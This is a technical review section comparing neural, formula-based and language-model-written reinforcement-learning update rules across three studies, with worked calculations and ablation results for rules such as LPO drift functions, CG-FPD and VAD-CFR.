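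## Networks, formulas and model-written code compared

The rules in the earlier sections control different parts of training, so we can't tell from their results whether a network, a formula or a program is the best form for a learned rule. A 2025 study by Goldie and colleagues, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, comes closer to answering this because it applies several search methods to the same components. Two studies from 2026 let language models write much larger pieces of training code. Much of the code from these three studies is easy to read, but its names and comments often misdescribe what it does. Only one of the three teams removed parts of a finished rule to find out which ones mattered.

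### Five methods for the same components

Goldie and colleagues chose LPO's drift function, LPG and two learned optimisers, which turn gradients into changes to an agent's parameters. The simpler optimiser, "No Features", receives a parameter's value, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients. The other, OPEN, is the time-aware optimiser from the section on changing objectives. It also receives the parameter's layer and random noise. The team tested OPEN with and without memory.

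The first method trains a neural network, using meta-gradients for LPG and evolution strategies for the rest. The next three use distillation. The team generated artificial inputs, recorded the network's outputs and fitted three alternatives to them: a second network of the same size, a network with layers half as wide, and a formula built by an evolutionary search. In the last method, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote code in a loop modelled on the DiscoPOP search, starting from a hand-written function such as PPO's penalty.

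Co-Reyes and colleagues had evolved formulas directly for Q-learning. The team did not do this because every candidate would have needed its own agents, and formulas with different structures are hard to run in parallel on a GPU.

They trained the drift function and the memoryless optimisers either on the robot Ant or on four MinAtar games, then tested them on ten environments that included other robots, CartPole and a survival game. They trained LPG on grid worlds and tested it on MinAtar. Each score is an interquartile mean over 16 seeds, with returns divided by those of the original network. They also compared the number of environment samples, the time needed to run the search and to use its result, and interpretability, which they rated subjectively as low, medium or high. They ran each search only once, so the variation across the 16 seeds reflects differences between agents, not between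 searches.

### Where a formula matched its network

| Component | Inputs | Distilled network | Distilled formula | Code from o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPO's drift function | 2 | About as good as the original | About as good as the original | Worse on training tasks, best on new ones |
| No Features optimiser | 8 | Poor on Ant, where the original also failed | Poor; numerical errors on new tasks after MinAtar | Best on both |
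| OPEN without memory | 20 | Same size sometimes slightly better; smaller sometimes worse | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | 20 | Poor | Not tried | Better than the original on new tasks |
| LPG | 19 per step | Higher average on new tasks, but uncertain | Not tried | Not tried |

Replacing the network with a formula preserved performance only for the drift function. Lu and colleagues had also preserved performance with a drift function formula they wrote by hand. Goldie and colleagues attribute the failures on the optimisers mainly to the number of inputs, because the space of possible formulas grows exponentially with formula length.

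The cases also differ in ways other than the number of inputs. The No Features network had already failed on Ant before distillation, so an accurate copy of it would also perform badly. An optimiser's errors also affect every parameter at every step, whereas an error in a drift function changes only how strongly the agent limits its policy updates. Distilling versions of OPEN retrained with 4, 8 and 12 inputs would separate the effect of input count from these other causes.

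The language model's optimisers did well on unseen tasks, but they used a learning rate that the team had tuned for a standard optimiser in each environment, including the test environments. The learned networks had no such setting. The program the model wrote for No Features on Ant adds a blend of two running averages to the gradient and scales the sum up or down by 5 per cent. When gradients are steady, the sum is twice the gradient, so the program behaves like ordinary gradient descent with the learning rate doubled. The team did not test whether the 5 per cent adjustment helps.

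LPG has no entry in the last column because the method needs a working program to start from, and the team found no practical one for a rule with unlabelled predictions. For OPEN with memory, the best program was very close to Adam, its starting point, and later attempts to use more of the inputs made performance much worse. The results come from an early-2025 model, so newer models might handle the twenty inputs better.

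Fitting the distilled versions requires no extra environment samples, but the team chose among them by training agents with them, which does require samples. The claim in the paper's summary that distillation needs no extra samples is therefore true only of the fitting.

### What a distilled formula reveals

The formula distilled from the drift function trained on Ant looks forbidding as printed. After cancelling minus signs and combining constants, it becomes

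f = [ tanh(tanh²(log r)) + 0.98 · (log r)² ] / D,

D = max( tanh(0.19 · |A|), max(0.5 − A, 1 − r, 0.53)/1.28 ).

The formula can be simplified further, though the calculations here are this report's own and use the paper's rounded constants. D is 0.41 for advantages between 0 and about 2.3 and ratios above 0.47. When the ratio r is close to 1, both terms in the numerator are close to (log r)², so for advantages in that range the formula is roughly 4.8 · (log r)² and doesn't depend on the advantage. At A = −1, it is about 1.7 · (log r)².

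This formula penalises changes to the ratio in either direction, almost three times as strongly for a moderately good action as for a moderately bad one. Lu and colleagues' formula applies almost no penalty to small changes and none when the ratio moves against the advantage. Yet each formula matched the performance of the network it imitated. The two networks came from separate searches and may have learned different penalties, or the exact shape of the penalty may not matter much on these tasks. Training agents with 4.8 · (log r)² alone would be an easy way to test how much of the formula is needed.

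It is easier to explain why another formula fails. The one distilled from OPEN on Ant reduces to

update = −0.00041 − c · noise,

where c stays between 0.00011 and 0.00014. Nothing in it depends on the direction of the gradient, so an agent trained with it cannot learn from its rewards.

### Two programs with opposite effects

The programs that o3-mini wrote for the drift function are shorter and have comments. Both searches started from PPO's penalty. The program from the Ant search, `log_clip_penalty_v2`, is

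f = |A| · (log r − ε)² for a good action once log r exceeds ε,

f = |A| · (−ε − log r)² for a bad action once log r is below −ε,

and zero otherwise, with ε = 0.2. The program from the MinAtar search, `log_poly_clip`, is

f = max( 0, A · ( x²/2 − log(1 + x²/2) ) ), with x = log(r)/ε.

The table gives the push on an action's probability, calculated here in the same way as for Discovered Policy Optimisation.

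| Advantage A | Ratio r | PPO | Discovered Policy Optimisation | Ant program | MinAtar program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.51 | −6.43 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.28 | 2.03 | −25.7 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 | +0.97 | −1.00 |

Despite its name, the Ant program never clips good actions. The push to raise their probability falls to 40 per cent of its unpenalised value at r = 3.3, then rises again. Like LPO, the program has rollback for bad actions, raising their probability again once r falls below 0.6. Doubling the advantage A doubles the push, whereas LPO damps the effect of extreme advantages.

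The MinAtar program does the reverse. The expression in brackets is never negative, so multiplying it by a negative advantage gives a negative number, which the maximum then replaces with zero. Bad actions therefore carry no penalty, however far their probability falls, while good actions get a strong rollback above r = 1.19. A comment in the code accurately describes this line as multiplying by the advantage and enforcing non-negativity, but leaves out that this removes the penalty for bad actions.

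Goldie and colleagues expected both programs to generalise well because they are close to PPO. That explanation is doubtful, because the calculation shows that the two programs depart from PPO in opposite directions. Both are valid drift functions, so telling them apart requires an experiment. One option is to replace one half of each program with PPO's clipping, as suggested for Discovered Policy Optimisation.

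The published search log contains something close to an ablation. PPO's penalty scored 0.970, and the Ant program, the first proposal to run without an error, scored 0.975. The next proposal applied the same squared penalty to changes in both directions and scored 0.941. The drop suggests that it helps to penalise only changes in the direction of the advantage. But the log has only one score for each program and no measure of noise, so the Ant program's 0.005 lead over PPO may be noise.

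Reading the code was most useful for a program that failed, a ten-step optimiser that o3-mini wrote for OPEN without memory, with a comment on every step. One step multiplies each update by 1 − d, where d is the depth of the layer, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last, so the last layer's parameters never change. Another step divides by the activity of the neuron plus 10⁻⁷. If a neuron is completely inactive, this turns the small exploration noise into updates of about 100,000 times the learning rate. The comments describe these steps as a damping factor and a normalisation. Either step could explain the failure, and correcting each one separately and retraining would show which did.

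Goldie and colleagues rated the language model's programs as the most interpretable results, partly because the model generates a plain-text explanation with each proposal. But the model generates that explanation before any agent has trained with the program, so it is a hypothesis about the program. The code is better evidence of the direction in which a line changes the policy, but only an experiment can show whether the change helps.

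### Language models that write whole update rules

A drift function is one term in a human-designed algorithm. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) searches over complete update rules, including any extra networks a rule needs, and fixes only the policy network, the optimiser and the training loop. GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5 Opus creates new rules by rewriting one major part of an existing rule or combining two rules. To encourage new ideas, the prompts forbid standard mechanisms such as value functions, bootstrapping and policy gradients.

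Each candidate trained agents on five environments with five seeds each. Its fitness was the average of the agents' best returns at any point in training, rescaled for each environment. Each generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, and each search ran for ten generations. GPT-5.2's best rules reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for Claude's, so the team kept one rule from each of the two GPT-5.2 searches.

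The first, CG-FPD, learns a model of the environment and plans with it. At each update it samples short action sequences around the policy's current choice, predicts their outcomes, and scores each sequence by its predicted reward and the chance that the episode continues. It repeats this for several rounds, concentrating the samples on high-scoring sequences. It then averages the sequences' first actions, giving more weight to higher scores, and trains the policy to imitate that average. For example, if three sequences score 2, 1 and 0 and begin with the actions 1, 0 and −1, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the target action is about 0.58.

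The second, DF-CWP-CP, also learns a model, but it improves the policy by differentiating through short simulated sequences. It gives less weight to predictions it estimates to be unreliable and adds a bonus for actions that strongly affect the predicted outcome.

The table shows the average best return on six of the ten test environments. SAC is a standard hand-written method for continuous actions.

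| Environment | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −128 | – | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | −64 | – | −91 | −79 |
| Lunar lander | 247 | – | 241 | 261 |
| Cheetah | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Walker | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |

The evolved rules are competitive on some tasks and clearly ahead on the swimmer, which wasn't part of the search. On the walker they reach about half of PPO's return or less. The comparison also favors the evolved rules because it uses each agent's best checkpoint, and Sygkounas and colleagues note that performance often rose and then fell before training ended. They also tuned the evolved rules' internal settings after the search, but describe no similar tuning for the baselines.

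The names of these rules don't reliably describe them. The main text expands CG-FPD as "Confidence-Guided Forward Policy Distillation", while the appendix expands it as "Cross-Entropy Guided Fractal Plan Distillation". DF-CWP-CP also has two expansions. "Cross-entropy" is at least accurate, since the planner concentrates its samples with the cross-entropy method. But CG-FPD uses both cross-entropy methods and imitation learning, which the prompt had ruled out. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the discovered rules recombine existing mechanisms.

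Their explanation for CG-FPD is that planning supplies several steps of foresight, and that keeping only the first action limits the damage from errors in the learned model. The one ablation of a discovered rule doesn't test this, because it adds a part to the planner, a value estimate for the end of each imagined sequence, instead of removing one. The best return fell on all three environments reported, for example from 241 to 195 on the lunar lander. They conclude that CG-FPD isn't limited by a lack of long-range predictions and that a learned value biases its planning. A simpler possibility is that this particular value estimate, which they normalised and squashed before adding it to the score, was poor. One could test the role of foresight by shortening the imagined sequences to a single step and changing nothing else.

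They report no ablation of DF-CWP-CP, although its bonus for influential actions, which the code calls a "controllability prior", should be tested separately. Suppose the predicted desirability of an action a is −a², so the best action is 0. The sensitivity of that score to the action is 2|a|, which is zero at the best action and increases with distance from it. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the total −a² + 0.2|a| is highest at a = 0.1 and a = −0.1. The bonus moves the policy off the optimum in this example, although it could still help early on in tasks with sparse rewards, as the team intended.

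### VAD-CFR and the parts that mattered

Li, Schultz and colleagues tested a model-written rule much more thoroughly in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). They used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code with a language model (here Gemini 2.5 Pro), to improve counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) and other methods for games with hidden information, such as poker.

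CFR updates a table instead of a neural network. For each situation a player can recognise, it keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the current strategy did. It then plays actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. Totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The output is an average of the strategies from all iterations. Its usual score is exploitability, the amount an ideal opponent could gain against it.

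The search produced VAD-CFR, short for Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR. It makes five main changes:

- It discounts old positive and negative regrets at different rates.
- It adjusts those rates to a running measure of how large recent regrets are, called volatility.
- It multiplies new positive regrets by 1.1.
- It counts the latest regret a second time, as a prediction of the next one, and raises the totals to the power of 1.5, which turns probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 into 0.84 and 0.16.
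- It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average.

After 1,000 iterations, VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games when compared with hand-designed versions of CFR. The search had used four of the games. Li and colleagues then removed one part at a time from the finished algorithm. The table gives their logarithmic scores as factors, where 2 means exploitability doubled.

| Part removed | Four training games | Fourteen other games |
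|---|---|---|
| Volatility tracking | 7.0 | 1.07 |
| Boost of 1.1 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Prediction and the power of 1.5 | about 11 million | 8.0 |
| Different discounts | about 16,000 | 12 |
| Delay before averaging | about 180,000 | 101 |

The feature that gave the algorithm its name makes almost no difference on the other games. The result was similar for SHOR-PSRO, the study's second discovery, which chooses among a growing population of strategies. The "smoothed hybrid" in its name refers to blending in the best single strategy, and removing that blend slightly improved results on the other games.

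The code may explain why volatility tracking adds so little. The regret accumulator keeps one running measure of volatility, and its interface suggests that a single accumulator serves every situation in the game. Each new situation contributes a tenth of the measure, so about 90 per cent of it comes from the last 22 situations the program visited. In a game with 20,000 situations, that is too few to show much about how play is changing from one iteration to the next. Keeping a separate measure for each situation would show whether the problem is volatility tracking itself or only this implementation.

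Li and colleagues explain each of the three important parts, and the ablations support these explanations to different degrees. They write that the discount on negative regrets decays rapidly towards zero, acting as an almost instant "forget-gate". But without the volatility adjustment, the multiplier is t^−0.1/(t^−0.1 + 1), which falls only from 0.5 at the first iteration to 0.33 at the thousandth. The algorithm forgets quickly because the multiplier is applied repeatedly (five multiplications by 0.5 leave only 3 per cent), not because it shrinks. The ablation raised the exponent from −0.1 to 1.5, which keeps nearly all of a negative regret after the first few iterations. It shows that forgetting bad results quickly is valuable, but not that −0.1 is better than 0, which would give a constant multiplier of 0.5.

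The explanation for the delay is stronger. Li and colleagues say that it keeps noisy early strategies out of the average. If each iteration t has weight t², the first 500 of 1,000 iterations make up an eighth of the total weight, which could be enough to keep a good final strategy exploitable. But the cutoff is tied to the length of the test, so anyone who stopped after 500 iterations would have no average to use. Weights of t¹⁰ would reduce the early share to 0.05 per cent without a cutoff, so comparing the two methods would show whether the abrupt delay is needed.

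The prediction step is less clear because the ablation removed both the extra count of the latest regret and the power of 1.5 at once. A comment in the code says the step projects regrets after the current update, but according to the interface, the program has already made that update by then.

The team also built a shorter algorithm, WOP-CFR, from the three important parts and a fixed t² weighting. Its exploitability was typically 24 per cent lower than VAD-CFR's on the fourteen other games, but about six times as high on the training games. Like Discovered Policy Optimisation, WOP-CFR is a surrogate, but ablations guided the choice of what to keep. Removing the volatility tracking or the boost alone had made results slightly worse, but removing both along with the other extras made them better, so the effects of the parts are not additive.

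The 24 per cent figure is probably somewhat optimistic. Li and colleagues used results on the same fourteen games to decide which parts mattered, so those games were no longer a fresh test for WOP-CFR. Eleven of them also belong to the same families as the training games. The algorithm comes from a single search, and repeating that search would show whether quick forgetting, prediction and delayed averaging appear again or whether another set of parts can work as well.
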